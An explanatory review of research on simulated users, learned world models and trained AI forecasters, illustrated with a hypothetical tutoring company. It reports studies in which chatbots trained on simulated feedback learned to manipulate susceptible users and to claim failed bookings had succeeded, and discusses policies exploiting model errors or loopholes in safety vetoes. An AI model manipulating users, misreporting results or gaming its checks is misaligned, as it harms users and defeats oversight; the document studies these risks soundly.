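Developers train chatbots to be helpful and clear, which prepares them poorly to play a user who is confused or in a hurry. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) therefore used 343,951 real ChatGPT conversations to train a model, UserLM-8b, to predict what the user would write next and when the user would end the conversation.

One test of simulated users is particularly relevant to simulated pupils. The simulated user asks a multiple-choice question, and the assistant says it isn't sure and asks the user for the answer. GPT-4o, playing the user, tried to answer in 61% of cases, and UserLM-8b in only 6%. A simulated pupil who already knows the answer could appear to learn from any hint.

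Naous and colleagues also had GPT-4o help simulated users with 65 maths and programming tasks. GPT-4o scored 74.6% when the user was also played by GPT-4o, and 57.4% when the user was played by UserLM-8b. The researchers consider the lower figure more realistic, but no real users attempted these tasks.

In the τ-bench study, people did attempt the tasks, and Zhou and colleagues scored how closely each simulator matched people's behaviour, ratings and success rates. UserLM-8b scored 62.0 out of 100, compared with 76.0 for the best general-purpose model and 92.7 for groups of people compared with each other. The agent did worse with UserLM-8b and three other specially trained user models than with people, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the user models' difficulty in following complex instructions. A simulator can therefore make a task harder without being more like a person.

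### Whether a more realistic simulator trains a better assistant

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, judged user simulators by the assistants trained with them. They trained copies of one small model in simulated conversations of up to five turns, varying only the simulated user, and two language models scored each conversation. One simulator was a general-purpose model instructed to play a user, and another was the same model after further training on messages from real users.

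They then paired the trained assistants both with simulators used in their training and with other simulators. The table shows the average scores out of 100.

| Simulated user in the test | Untrained assistant | Trained with role-play | Trained with the real-text simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Real-text simulator | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| Another real-text simulator, new to all assistants | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |

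Training with the role-playing simulator raised the assistant's score with that simulator by 20 points. But when 283 people compared replies side by side, they preferred this assistant to the untrained one 50.6% of the time, which is not a detectable improvement. They preferred the assistant trained with the real-text simulator to the untrained one 58.1% of the time. The role-play result resembles the over-optimisation described earlier, except that the predictor here is a simulated user.

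It also seems to conflict with CollabLLM, whose role-playing simulator did produce a chatbot that people liked better. The two studies used different models and prompts. CollabLLM's reward also included checks against a real article or a correct answer, while Suh and colleagues relied entirely on scores from models. Neither study shows which of these differences matters.

Suh and colleagues tried to improve the role-playing simulator by starting from real users' first messages and by adding personalities such as an impatient user. Both changes helped on a benchmark of real requests, but not enough to match the real-text simulator. Using a larger model for role-playing brought no significant gain, while using a larger real-text simulator significantly raised the assistant's win rate against the untrained one, from 68% to 75%. The benchmark's requests came from the same collection of conversations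 as the real-text simulator's training data, which may have favoured it, but the comparison with 283 people did not have this problem.

The gap between assistants also widened as conversations with the real-text simulator went on, so a test of only the first few turns would understate it. Suh and colleagues warn that a simulator has to stay realistic as training changes the assistant. They trained theirs on people's conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which may be a poor guide to how people would react to a new style of reply. They suggest retraining the simulator repeatedly, or starting simulations from points in real conversations and running them for only a few turns.

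### Simulations of particular people

A company could instead simulate each pupil individually. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) describes simulations of 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer talked to each person for about two hours, and Claude Opus 5.5 then used the transcript to answer survey questions as that person.

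| Basis for the prediction | Survey answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Demographic details | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Predictions based on demographic details were barely more accurate than giving everyone the most common answer, while predictions based on an interview closed nearly half of the remaining gap to people's consistency with their own answers. An earlier version of the study reported an accuracy of 85%, which *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains was a percentage of that consistency. The paper also notes that the study compared recorded answers and did not test conversations or follow people over time.

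The simulations did worse at predicting behaviour. In five economic games with real money, the most detailed simulations were no more accurate than predicting that everyone would make the average choice. Park and colleagues also repeated five social-science experiments with simulated participants. Even when the simulations used interviews and surveys, they exaggerated the effects by a median factor of 4.9.

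Exaggeration would not necessarily mislead the tutor, because multiplying every effect by 5 leaves the best hint unchanged. The simulated and real effects were strongly correlated (r = 0.92), but five experiments are weak evidence. Small effects are a greater concern. When the real effect in one experiment was close to zero, simulations based on demographics gave a significant positive effect and those based on surveys alone gave a significant negative one. A single hint's effect after two years is likely to be also close to zero.

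### Policies that pick out susceptible users

An accurate simulation of many different people can also teach a policy to treat some of them badly. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the users asked a therapy chatbot about harmful urges, such as the temptation to use drugs. Most gave good ratings for sensible advice, but some gave good ratings for encouraging the urges.

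Even when only 2% of users were susceptible in this way, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The descriptions implied that these users were gullible or overdependent, but the result held when Williams and colleagues removed that clue.

A company might miss this because it barely changes average satisfaction. Suppose each user gives 1 for the kind of reply they like and 0 for the other kind. A chatbot that always gives sensible advice averages 0.98, and one that encourages the susceptible 2% but gives everyone else sensible advice averages 1.00. Training favours the second chatbot, even though its average is only 0.02 higher. In the experiment, standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language did not detect the change either.

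Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Adding safety examples to the training data did little, even when they made up 75% of it. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the data worked better in some settings. But in a booking task, where the chatbot had learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded, it stopped making this claim and instead talked users out of booking.

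The researchers designed the simulated users to be exploitable, so the experiment shows what training can do with such users but not how common such users are. Most conversations lasted only one or two turns. Training on conversations of up to ten turns was unstable and did not make the behaviour worse.

Suh and colleagues add a way to detect one version of the problem. An assistant that has learned the quirks of one simulated user should score worse when tested with others, as their role-play-trained assistant did. This test would miss a weakness that all the simulators share, as well as manipulation that also works on real people. To detect such manipulation, the company would have to look at outcomes separately for different kinds of pupil, because a tutor might, for example, give full solutions only to anxious pupils, who rate them highly and learn little from them.

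### What a simulated pupil would have to forget

All these studies measured results during a conversation or soon after it. To stand in for a real pupil, the tutor's simulated pupil would also have to forget like one, at a rate that depends on how she learned.

Suppose a worked solution leaves 90% of pupils able to solve a type of equation, and each month 7% of those who can still solve it forget how. A guiding question leaves only 70% able to solve it, but the monthly loss is 3%. With these invented numbers, the share of pupils who can still solve the equation changes as follows.

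| Time since the lesson | Worked solution | Guiding question |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 70% |
| 1 month | 84% | 68% |
| 6 months | 58% | 58% |
| 24 months | 16% | 34% |

Now suppose the simulated pupils forget at 5% a month regardless of how they learned. After two years the simulator predicts 26% for the worked solution and 20% for the guiding question, so it rewards the wrong one. Its average prediction over both groups is 23%, close to the true 25%, so comparing only the averages would not reveal the mistake.

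A language model doesn't forget in this way by itself. If the lesson is still in its input when it takes the simulated late test, it can look up the method, and if the company deletes the lesson, the model loses all of it. The company could leave the lesson in and tell the model that two years have passed, but the model would have to guess how much a pupil remembers. It might also solve the equation simply because it can, much as GPT-4o answered questions it was supposed to be asking.

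The company could instead keep a separate numerical estimate of each simulated pupil's skills. The estimate would rise with practice and fall with time, at rates fitted to real pupils' records, and the language model would write answers to match. The simulation would also have to include what happens between the lesson and the test, because later schoolwork gives pupils more practice with equations, and a tutor that makes them reluctant to work alone may reduce that practice. Small errors could compound over the many turns needed to simulate two years of lessons.

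To check the simulator, the company needs records of pupils who were randomly assigned a teaching method and took unaided tests at several delays, such as a day, a month, six months and two years. It should test different pupils at each delay, because taking a test is practice and slows forgetting. The simulator would have to predict the difference between teaching methods at each delay. About 390 pupils per method at each delay would be enough to detect a true difference of 10 percentage points, but detecting a 2-point difference would take far more. The company should also use results that the language model could not have read in training, because otherwise the model might recall the results instead of predicting them.

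Old records do not cover the tutor's new hints, so the company could compare the simulator's predictions with real results after one month, six months and so on up to two years. In the example above, the one-month results would show that pupils given worked solutions were still ahead but already forgetting faster. That would be enough to reject a simulator with a single rate of forgetting, long before the late test.

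## Learned world models and the growth of error with the horizon

A world model learns from data how one state of the environment leads to the next, so it could cover a pupil's homework, holidays and changes of teacher as well as her lessons. Developers get a long forecast by using each predicted state as the starting point for the next prediction, which also carries the model's mistakes forward.

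### Training inside the model

Chai and Peng (2026), in *RadioDreamer*, apply the method to mobile networks. The state is a map of signal strength across a city, and an action changes the power and tilt of the antennas. Training has four steps:

1. Fit: the world model learns from recorded maps and antenna settings to predict the maps that follow.
2. Roll out: the researchers freeze the model and start from the latest real map. The policy chooses an action, the model predicts the next state, the policy chooses again, and so on.
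3. Score: a separate reward model rates each imagined state and action.
4. Update: the learning algorithm adjusts the policy towards actions that earn a high total reward.

No real antenna changes during the last three steps. Chai and Peng report a total reward 8.8% higher than that of policies trained without a world model.

The tutor company could fit a model to school records that show how pupils' skills change from week to week under different teaching. It could then use the model to simulate 104 weeks of lessons for a pupil and reward the tutor for the simulated result of the late test.

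### The simulation lemma

The simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh published in 2002, limits how wrong such a forecast can be. It compares the total reward that one policy earns in the real environment with the total it earns in the model. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state it with these quantities:

- γ is the discount factor, as before, and every reward lies between 0 and 1.
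- V(x) is the policy's value in the real environment, meaning the expected sum of its discounted rewards from state x onwards. V̂(x) is its value in the model.
- ε_R is the largest error in the model's expected reward for any state.
- ε_T is the largest error in the model's next-state probabilities for any state, adding up the absolute differences over all possible next states.

The lemma then says that, for every state,

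|V(x) − V̂(x)| ≤ ε_R/(1 − γ) + γε_T/(2(1 − γ)²).

The quantity 1/(1 − γ) is the effective horizon, roughly the number of future steps that matter, and it equals 100 when γ is 0.99. The reward error adds at most ε_R to the total error at each of those steps, so the first term grows in proportion to the horizon.

A wrong next state can cause a larger error because it can make every later reward wrong. At each step, the model misplaces up to ε_T/2 of the probability. The bound is halved because the sum of differences counts misplaced probability twice, once where it is missing and once where it is extra. Each misplacement can change the total by up to a whole horizon's worth of reward, and it can happen at every step, so the second term grows with the square of the horizon.

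The table shows the result for a model that predicts rewards perfectly but misplaces 1% of the probability at each step, so ε_T is 0.02.

| Effective horizon | Highest possible value | Simulation lemma's bound | Lobel and Parr's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 99 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9,990 | 909 |

Each tenfold increase in the horizon raises the lemma's bound about a hundredfold. The last figure is far too high, since two values between 0 and 1,000 can't differ by 9,990. The lemma keeps charging for new mistakes on paths that have already gone wrong. Lobel and Parr count only the paths that are still right, which gives

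|V(x) − V̂(x)| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R)/(1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2)).

A two-state example in the same paper has exactly this error, so no tighter bound is possible under the same assumptions. The possible error therefore grows roughly with the square of the horizon while the errors are small. Over longer horizons it levels off near its maximum, and by then the forecast may be worthless.

### How many paths stay faithful

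If the model has a 1% chance of departing from reality at each step, the share of simulated paths that still match reality after t steps is 0.99^t. That is 90% after 10 steps, 37% after 100 and 0.004% after 1,000.

If the tutor company simulated two years in 104 weekly steps, 35% of the paths would stay faithful. With 730 daily steps and the same error rate per step, fewer than 0.1% would. To keep half the daily paths faithful, the model would have to go wrong on fewer than one step in 1,000. A pupil's state is harder to predict a week ahead than a day ahead, so longer steps don't solve the problem by themselves.

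The tutor's reward is a single pass or fail at the end, so an error along the way can affect only that result, not a long series of rewards. The error in the predicted pass rate after t weeks is therefore at most 1 − 0.99^t, which at first grows in proportion to t rather than to t² as it can in the general case. But after 104 weeks this limit is 65 percentage points.

These figures describe the worst case. A model that predicts a pupil's cold in the wrong week may still predict her test result correctly, and errors that affect the predictions for two hints equally cancel when the company compares the hints. But the company can't tell from the lemma whether the errors will be harmless in these ways, and it is looking for effects far smaller than 65 points.

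### The policy moves away from the data

The simulation lemma compares the same policy in two environments, but training also uses the model to choose the policy. Lobel and Parr show that this doubles the bound, because the model may undervalue the best policy and overvalue the one that training selects. In the example with a horizon of 100, the loss could then be almost all 100 points.

The lemma also assumes that the error stays below ε_T in every state, but a developer can usually measure only the average error on data collected by an earlier policy. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a version of the lemma for this situation. Its bound has one term for the model's error on the data and another for the difference between the new policy and the earlier one.

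Suppose 99% of recorded steps start from familiar states, where the model goes wrong 0.5% of the time, and 1% start from unfamiliar states, where it goes wrong half the time. Its average error is 1%, and about 37% of simulated paths run for 100 steps without an error. Now suppose training changes the tutor's methods so that 5% of steps start from unfamiliar states. The model is the same, but its average error rises to 3%, and only 5% of paths run for 100 steps without an error.

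Training will push the policy towards those unfamiliar states wherever the model is too optimistic about them, just as it selected overrated hints earlier. The policy can also exploit several of the world model's errors at once. If the model underestimates both how much pupils forget over the summer and how tired they get in long lessons, the tutor can get a high predicted outcome by cramming the whole course into long lessons in June.

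### Short rollouts, value estimates and penalties

Researchers who trained robots and game-playing programs in world models before 2025 had three standard responses to the growth of error. The simplest was to start each simulation from a real recorded state and run it for only a few steps. If each step has a 1% chance of error, about 95% of simulations are still accurate after five steps. But the policy receives no reward for anything that would happen after the simulation stops.

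To include later consequences, developers added a learned estimate of the value of the state where the short simulation ends. The tutor company could simulate four weeks and then predict the late result from the pupil's simulated skills. If the model has a 1% chance of going wrong each week and the final estimate is never off by more than 5 percentage points, the total error is at most about 9 points, compared with 65 for the full simulation. However, the final estimate is in effect a surrogate index, with the same weaknesses, and most of the forecast now depends on it.

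Developers could also subtract a penalty for uncertainty, so that the policy maximises

r(x, a) − λu(x, a).

Here u measures the model's uncertainty, for instance by how much the predictions of several models trained on the same data differ, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the penalty is always at least as large as the value that a model error could add, a policy's penalised value in the model can't exceed its real value, even if the policy exploits model errors.

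This guarantee requires a large penalty. With an effective horizon of 100, misplacing 1% of the probability can raise the value by as much as 0.99, so the penalty would cancel nearly all of a reward that can't exceed 1. A smaller penalty discourages unfamiliar states but guarantees nothing. As with ensembles of predictors, disagreement between models also doesn't reveal the mistakes they share.

Lobel and Parr's bound can't be tightened, so *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) argues that improvement has to come from how developers train the model. It proposes a minimax objective, which minimises the worst case rather than the average.

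### Language models as world models

Language models can simulate websites, command lines and office software by writing what the software would display. Using the real software for training can be slow and expensive, and some actions, such as deleting an item from a live website, can't be undone.

*Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes DreamGym, a system that trains agents in a simulation run by a learned world model. The model takes as input the task, the history so far and a few similar past transitions, then generates step-by-step reasoning about what the agent's action would do. It predicts the next state and the reward, which is 1 if the agent completes the task and 0 otherwise. Training entirely in the simulation matched standard reinforcement learning in real environments. Agents that trained in the simulation before moving to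 the real environment did over 40% better than agents trained only in the real one, while using less than 10% as much real data.

Chen and colleagues argue that training needs varied, informative experience that gets cause and effect right, not a perfectly realistic environment. However, the same model generates both the events and the reward, so a policy can exploit errors in either.

In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), the Qwen Team trained world models on more than 10 million recorded interactions with seven kinds of environment, including command lines, phone apps and web search. A judge compared the environments' predicted responses with their real ones. The best Qwen model scored 58.7 out of 100, slightly more than GPT-5.4's 58.3, but the Qwen model scored only 37.8 on web search.

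The team then used this world model to train smaller agents and tested them on real tasks. The table shows the results for an agent with 35 billion parameters.

| Test | Before simulated training | After plain simulation | After simulation with instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool Decathlon (software tasks) | 32.4 | 31.5 | 36.1 |
| MCPMark (software tasks) | 21.5 | 24.6 | 33.8 |
| WideSearch (collecting facts from the web) | 34.0 | not reported | 50.3 |

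Plain simulation had little effect on the software tasks. The gains came from adding instructions that specified what the simulated databases contained, what each response should include and which errors to introduce. The team wrote these instructions from successful runs in real environments, so the gains still depended on real records. They also depended on the quality of the simulator. On Claw-Eval, a test of everyday computer work, training with a general-purpose model as the simulator raised the score from 65.4 to 66.7, while the specialised world model raised it to 69.7.

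For WideSearch, the world model simulated a search engine that returned facts about invented worlds. The agent trained on it scored 50.3, compared with 45.6 for the same agent trained on a live search engine. The simulated engine was designed to leave details out of its search results, so the agent learned to open more full pages, going from about 2.5 per task to 4. The agent trained on the live engine dropped to 1.5. The Qwen Team wanted the extra page-opening, and it probably helped. But the change also shows that an agent picks up habits suited to its simulator, and it could learn a harmful habit the same way.

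### Hallucination drift

*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of text-based world models, describes "hallucination drift", in which an agent explores states absent from the simulator's training data and the simulator's responses diverge from those of any real environment. *EnvSimBench* (2026) warns that agents trained in such a simulator optimise against corrupted rewards.

The drift is not always severe. *From Word to World* (2025) found that agents' success rates in a language world model stayed close to their real success rates even when the room layout or room type was new. The survey also describes Simia-RL, in which training in a simulated office worked better than training in the real environment, perhaps because the simulated responses were more consistent.

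One remedy in the survey is to keep the state in a database, so that the simulator can't lose or fabricate a file's contents. The tutor company's numerical record of each pupil's skills would serve a similar purpose. But a database follows exact rules, whereas the company can only estimate how fast a pupil forgets.

Developers can also keep correcting the model with real outcomes. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026), a language model predicts the results of proposed AI research. The system carries out a few of the top-rated proposals and adds their results to the records used for later predictions. Testing these proposals is an efficient use of real experiments, because choosing the highest predictions also tends to choose overestimates. WMRL, a related method in the paper, uses predicted results as rewards and rescales them after real runs at every training step.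 The rescaling preserves the order of the predictions, so it can correct exaggeration but not a wrong ranking.

Both corrections depend on quick real results, which the tutor company doesn't have.

A world model can also help an agent without supplying its reward. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) trains an agent to predict the next state and rewards it for matching what happened. This training improved the agent's performance on two sets of tasks. After similar training, the Qwen Team's agent correctly predicted 78% of the environment's responses, up from 70%, and its score on a set of command-line tasks rose from 33.3 to 39.6.

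At 78% accuracy per step with independent errors, only about 9% of ten-step forecasts would be right at every step. Compounding errors do less harm to an agent working in the real environment, because it sees the real response after each action and can start its next prediction from there.

### Forecasts that block actions

A developer can use a world model's forecast to reject dangerous actions while rewarding the policy for something else. In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a research programme along these lines called "guaranteed safe AI". *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes such a system as having a world model, a safety specification that defines unacceptable states of the world, and a verifier that checks whether an action would violate the specification.

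*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called Scientist AI that could veto another AI system's actions. It would estimate the probability that a proposed action causes harm, and reject the action if the estimate exceeded a threshold.

The veto could fail if the model underestimates harm. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues respond by considering many theories of the world that fit the data. Averaging their risk estimates could hide a danger that only one theory predicts, so the veto uses the highest estimate from any theory that is still plausible enough. They prove that, with high probability, this estimate is never below the true risk, provided that the set of plausible theories is broad enough and the true theory was among the candidates from the start.

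One test of the idea used a game in which an agent chose among ten options up to 25 times, and the game exploded if a reward was too high. With a broad set of theories, the veto rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but little reward. With a narrow set, it rarely rejected anything and explosions were frequent. Even a veto that used the true risks allowed many explosions at a threshold of 10%, because a run of 25 actions, each with a 10% risk, has a 93% chance of at least one explosion. Small risks accumulate over the horizon, as model errors do. To keep the total risk below 10% over 100 actions, the threshold for each action would have to be about 0.1%.

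A policy has less to gain from the model's errors when the forecast is used to veto actions than when it is used as the reward. Any error that raises the reward benefits the policy, but once an action has passed a veto, a safer forecast adds nothing. The only errors that matter under a veto are therefore those that let a harmful action through.

How much the veto helps depends on how hard the agent searches. Suppose 1% of its plans are harmful, and the veto stops 98% of those and none of the others. About one in 5,000 plans that pass is then harmful. If harmful plans are always more profitable, and the agent takes the most profitable of 100 plans that passed, it will choose a harmful one about 2% of the time. If developers also train the agent on the profits from plans that pass, it can learn to produce harmful plans that the veto misses, and eventually most of its plans may be harmful. Bengio,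 Cohen and colleagues list as an open problem how to ensure that the agent has not learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, address the separate danger that a predictor might skew its forecasts to bring about some outcome. They would train it only to explain a fixed set of data and never reward it for what its forecasts cause. Under their assumptions, the probability of ending up with a dangerous predictor is at most C × R. R is the largest share, before training begins, of dangerous predictors at any level of training loss, and C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share.

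According to one argument, R is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated underestimates of risk, and C stays small because nothing in training rewards such coordination. This argument does not cover honest mistakes, adversarial queries or the safety of agents built around the predictor. An agent that searches for profitable plans can exploit the predictor's honest mistakes even if the predictor has no aims of its own.

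*AI Safety* (2026) recommends adding other controls that are at least partly independent of the predictor. In the example above, a second veto with fully independent errors would reduce the share of harmful plans that get through from 2% to 0.04%. If both vetoes were trained on the same data, the improvement would probably be much smaller.

The tutor company could reward the tutor for results on the one-month test and block any teaching method that a world model predicts would lower the late pass rate by more than 5 percentage points. This could stop heavy use of worked solutions that pupils soon forget, even if the model's forecasts were too rough to serve as a reward. But the tutor would not learn from the veto which of the permitted methods works best over two years, and the veto would allow several methods that each lowered the pass rate by 4 points.

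## Training AI forecasters on resolved questions

A world model forecasts a pupil's result by simulating her next two years week by week. An AI forecaster instead reads her record and the tutor's hint, reasons about them in words, and reports a probability that she will pass the late test. This avoids errors from a long chain of simulated states, but the forecast is only as good as the forecaster's judgment. Researchers have improved that judgment by training language models on resolved questions, which are forecasting questions whose answers are now known.

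### From dated news to a reward

Most of this work uses news, because it carries dates and covers thousands of events that soon turn out one way or the other. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, trained a forecaster in five steps:

1. Pick a past date and gather the news published up to then.
2. Have a language model use those articles to write a yes-or-no question about a later event, such as a court decision.
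3. Show the forecaster the question and the earlier articles, but nothing published after the date. It reasons in writing and ends with a probability, p. Repeat this until there are four forecasts.
4. Have another model read later news and establish what happened. This model never sees the forecasts.
5. Score the four forecasts and subtract their average from each score. Then adjust the forecaster so that reasoning with an above-average score becomes more likely.

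They used the log score, which is log p if the event happens and log(1 − p) if it doesn't. Like the Brier score, it is a proper scoring rule.

Suppose the four forecasts for one question are 0.2, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The table shows each forecast's score minus the average score. The last column gives the mean result over many similar questions where the event happens 70% of the time.

| Forecast | Event happens | Event doesn't happen | Mean over many questions |
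|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.92 | 0.88 | −0.38 |
| 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.41 | 0.12 |
| 0.7 | 0.33 | −0.10 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.59 | −1.20 | 0.05 |

On any single question, the most extreme forecast in the right direction scores best. A calibrated forecast of 0.7 scores better only over many questions, which is one reason the method needs thousands of them.

Training an AI forecaster on resolved questions requires no waiting, because the outcomes are already known. The tutor company could train one on the records of former pupils. It would hide everything in a pupil's record after a certain lesson, ask the forecaster for the probability that she passed the late test, and score the answer against her actual result.

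Turtel and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on 5,120 questions. They then tested it on 293 questions that people had written for Metaculus, a forecasting website. Its Brier score improved from 0.247 to 0.179. Always answering 50% would score 0.25, so the original model was barely better than that, and by the log score it was slightly worse. Taking the median of seven forecasts from the original model improved the Brier score only to 0.239, and a model seven times larger scored 0.211.

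Much of the gain was in calibration. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives many events a 70% chance each, about 70% of them happen. The average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies fell from 22 percentage points to 10.

### Log score, Brier score and accuracy

*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) rewarded forecasters with the Brier score, reversing its sign so that higher was better. The Brier and log scores differ mainly in how heavily they penalize confident forecasts that turn out wrong. If an event happens after a forecaster gave it a 1% chance, the Brier loss is 0.98 and the log score is −4.6. If the forecast was 0.1%, the Brier loss is hardly any larger, but the log score drops to −6.9. A few overconfident forecasts can therefore dominate training with the log score. The choice would probably matter little for the late test, where few pupils would have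 a chance near 0 or 1.

Han and colleagues also trained models on questions that had not yet resolved. Every evening at 20:00, their system collected 500 questions due to resolve the next day. The model had to search the web at least once before answering each question. The system stored the model's searches, reasoning and probabilities, looked up the answers at 20:30 the following evening, and updated the model. They trained three small models this way for eight days. All three became more accurate and better calibrated, and on a separate daily test some beat GPT-5.4 with web search.

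The tutor company could store forecasts for two years in the same way, but it would have replaced the model that made them long before it could score them.

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, wanted forecasters to name an outcome and not just judge one that somebody else had proposed. A typical question asks who will become Ukraine's prime minister. The forecaster gives its best answer and a probability, q, that the answer is right. The adapted Brier score is

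1 − (1 − q)² if the answer is right, and −q² if it is wrong.

A forecaster can always score 0 by reporting q = 0. If its answer has a true chance π of being right, its expected score is q(2π − q), which is highest when q = π.

They compared three rewards on the same data. One gave 1 for a right answer and ignored q, the stated probability, so the model had no incentive to report q honestly. Its Brier score fell below 0, the score it would have got by reporting zero confidence in every answer. By the formula, a forecaster's average score is negative when its stated confidence is more than twice its real chance of being right. For example, a forecaster that is right 20% of the time but claims 60% confidence averages −0.12.

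Training on the Brier score alone fixed the calibration but discouraged guessing. When a model reports its confidence honestly, its expected reward is the square of its chance of being right, so a guess with a 10% chance has an expected reward of only 0.01. The model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence in about 40% of cases. Adding the accuracy reward raises the expected reward for that guess to 0.11. Because the accuracy reward does not depend on stated confidence, the model still maximizes its expected reward by reporting its confidence honestly. With the combined reward, "Unknown" fell to about 4% of answers, accuracy was the highest, and the Brier score matched that of the model trained on the Brier score alone.

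This remedy applies to questions with many possible answers. For yes-or-no questions, which would include whether a pupil passes, Chandak and colleagues used the Brier score alone.

| | Turtel and colleagues | Han and colleagues | Chandak and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | Log score | Brier score | Accuracy plus Brier score |
| Training questions | 5,120 | Up to 500 a day for 8 days | About 54,000 |
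| Time from forecast to answer | Days to weeks | About a day | News stops a month before the answer |
| Size of main models (parameters) | 32 billion | 3 to 8 billion | 8 billion |

Chandak and colleagues' trained model had a better Brier score than GPT-OSS-120B, an open model 15 times its size, on 302 new questions from May to August 2025, though some larger models named the right answer more often. The same training raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model by 25 percentage points. Performance kept improving with more training questions, and the whole training set cost about $2,200 to write and filter.

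### Leaked answers

If a training question contains its own answer, a forecaster can get it right without learning to predict. Chandak and colleagues had a language model write questions from articles that reported the outcomes. They told the model not to give the answers away, but more than 40% of the questions they selected still contained the answer. Training on questions with these leaks made the forecaster worse, perhaps because it learned to look for the answer in the question.

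Leaks can also come from web searches. Publishers update old articles, and search engines may rank pages by what later proved important, so limiting a search by date doesn't reliably exclude later information. Chandak and colleagues therefore searched fixed monthly archives.

A model may also remember the answer from its original training, and telling it to ignore what it knows does not work well. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of Metaculus's analyses and about 80 outside sources, cites a test that showed a 52% gap in Brier score when models had to pretend not to know an outcome.

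This problem may affect Turtel and colleagues' results. They say that every training event resolved after the model's knowledge cutoff, but Chandak and colleagues note that Qwen3 has no official cutoff date and that its developers released it in April 2025, two months after the first test questions. The untrained model had memorized the same information and still scored 0.247, so memorization alone can't explain the improvement. Training could have taught the model to make better use of that information, though.

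School records have similar leaks. A teacher may revise a pupil's report after the late test, or the file may show which maths set she joined the following year.

### Questions written with hindsight

A question can reveal something about the future even if it doesn't contain its answer. In an example from Chandak and colleagues, the question is who will be confirmed as Ukraine's new prime minister by 17 July 2025, with a background note that parliament is due to vote. The news available to the forecaster stops a month earlier, so the forecaster may learn from the question that a change is coming. Training on many such questions gives a model practice at predicting the details of events, but less at judging whether those events will happen at all.

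News reports can also arrive late. If an article in June describes a discovery made in March, a question about the discovery may look like a forecast when the answer is already public. Chandak and colleagues searched for the earliest date of each event in their test set but judged this too expensive for the training set.

Turtel and colleagues avoided the main problem by writing questions only from news published before the forecast. They still discarded questions they couldn't resolve with high confidence. This may have introduced a milder bias, because a plan that is quietly dropped gets less news coverage than one that goes ahead.

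Live questions rule out both leaks and hindsight, but some answers may still be missing. Over five days, Han and colleagues' system dropped an average of 36% of its questions because it could not find an answer in time. Some events had been postponed or cancelled, so the remaining questions were not a random sample. The tutor company would likewise have no results for pupils who changed schools before the late test. If struggling pupils move more often, its forecaster would learn to be too optimistic.

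### Correlated questions and lucky forecasts

Five hundred questions can contain far less information than their number suggests. One of Han and colleagues' questions asks whether the highest temperature in Dallas on 18 April will be between 84 and 85°F. A heatwave would affect the answers to many questions like this, just as a fall in share prices would affect many questions about companies. If n questions come in groups of m, and the errors within a group have correlation ρ, they are worth about

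n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent questions. For 500 questions in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.5, that is only 91. Han and colleagues removed similar questions within each subject, but they tested all their saved models on a single day's questions.

Forecasts of AI progress may show correlated error on a larger scale. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. Some experts see this as one mistake affecting many related questions rather than dozens of separate failures.

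Training on outcomes can also reward bad reasoning that reached the right answer by luck. In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026) examined 150 attempts by leading AI systems to forecast 30 live questions from Polymarket, a prediction market. Attempts with reasoning errors, such as overstating the evidence, predicted the right outcome about as often as those without. Chai and colleagues therefore trained their own forecaster on grades for its research and reasoning instead of on outcomes. Thirty questions are too few to show that sound reasoning makes no difference to accuracy, but the result does show that a single outcome is weak evidence of how good the reasoning was.

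Luck also makes the winner of a large competition look more skilled than they are. Suppose 100 equally skilled forecasters each answer 300 questions, and luck independently changes each one's Brier score on a question with a standard deviation of 0.15. Their average scores will have a standard deviation of about 0.009. The best of the 100 will beat the group's average by about 0.022, for the same reason that the best of 100 hints looked better than it was.

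### How AI forecasters compare with people in 2026

ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. Its questions come from data series such as share prices, and from prediction markets and forecasting websites. Early in 2026, the institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reported that superforecasters led the best model by 0.017 Brier points and projected that AI would catch up in November.

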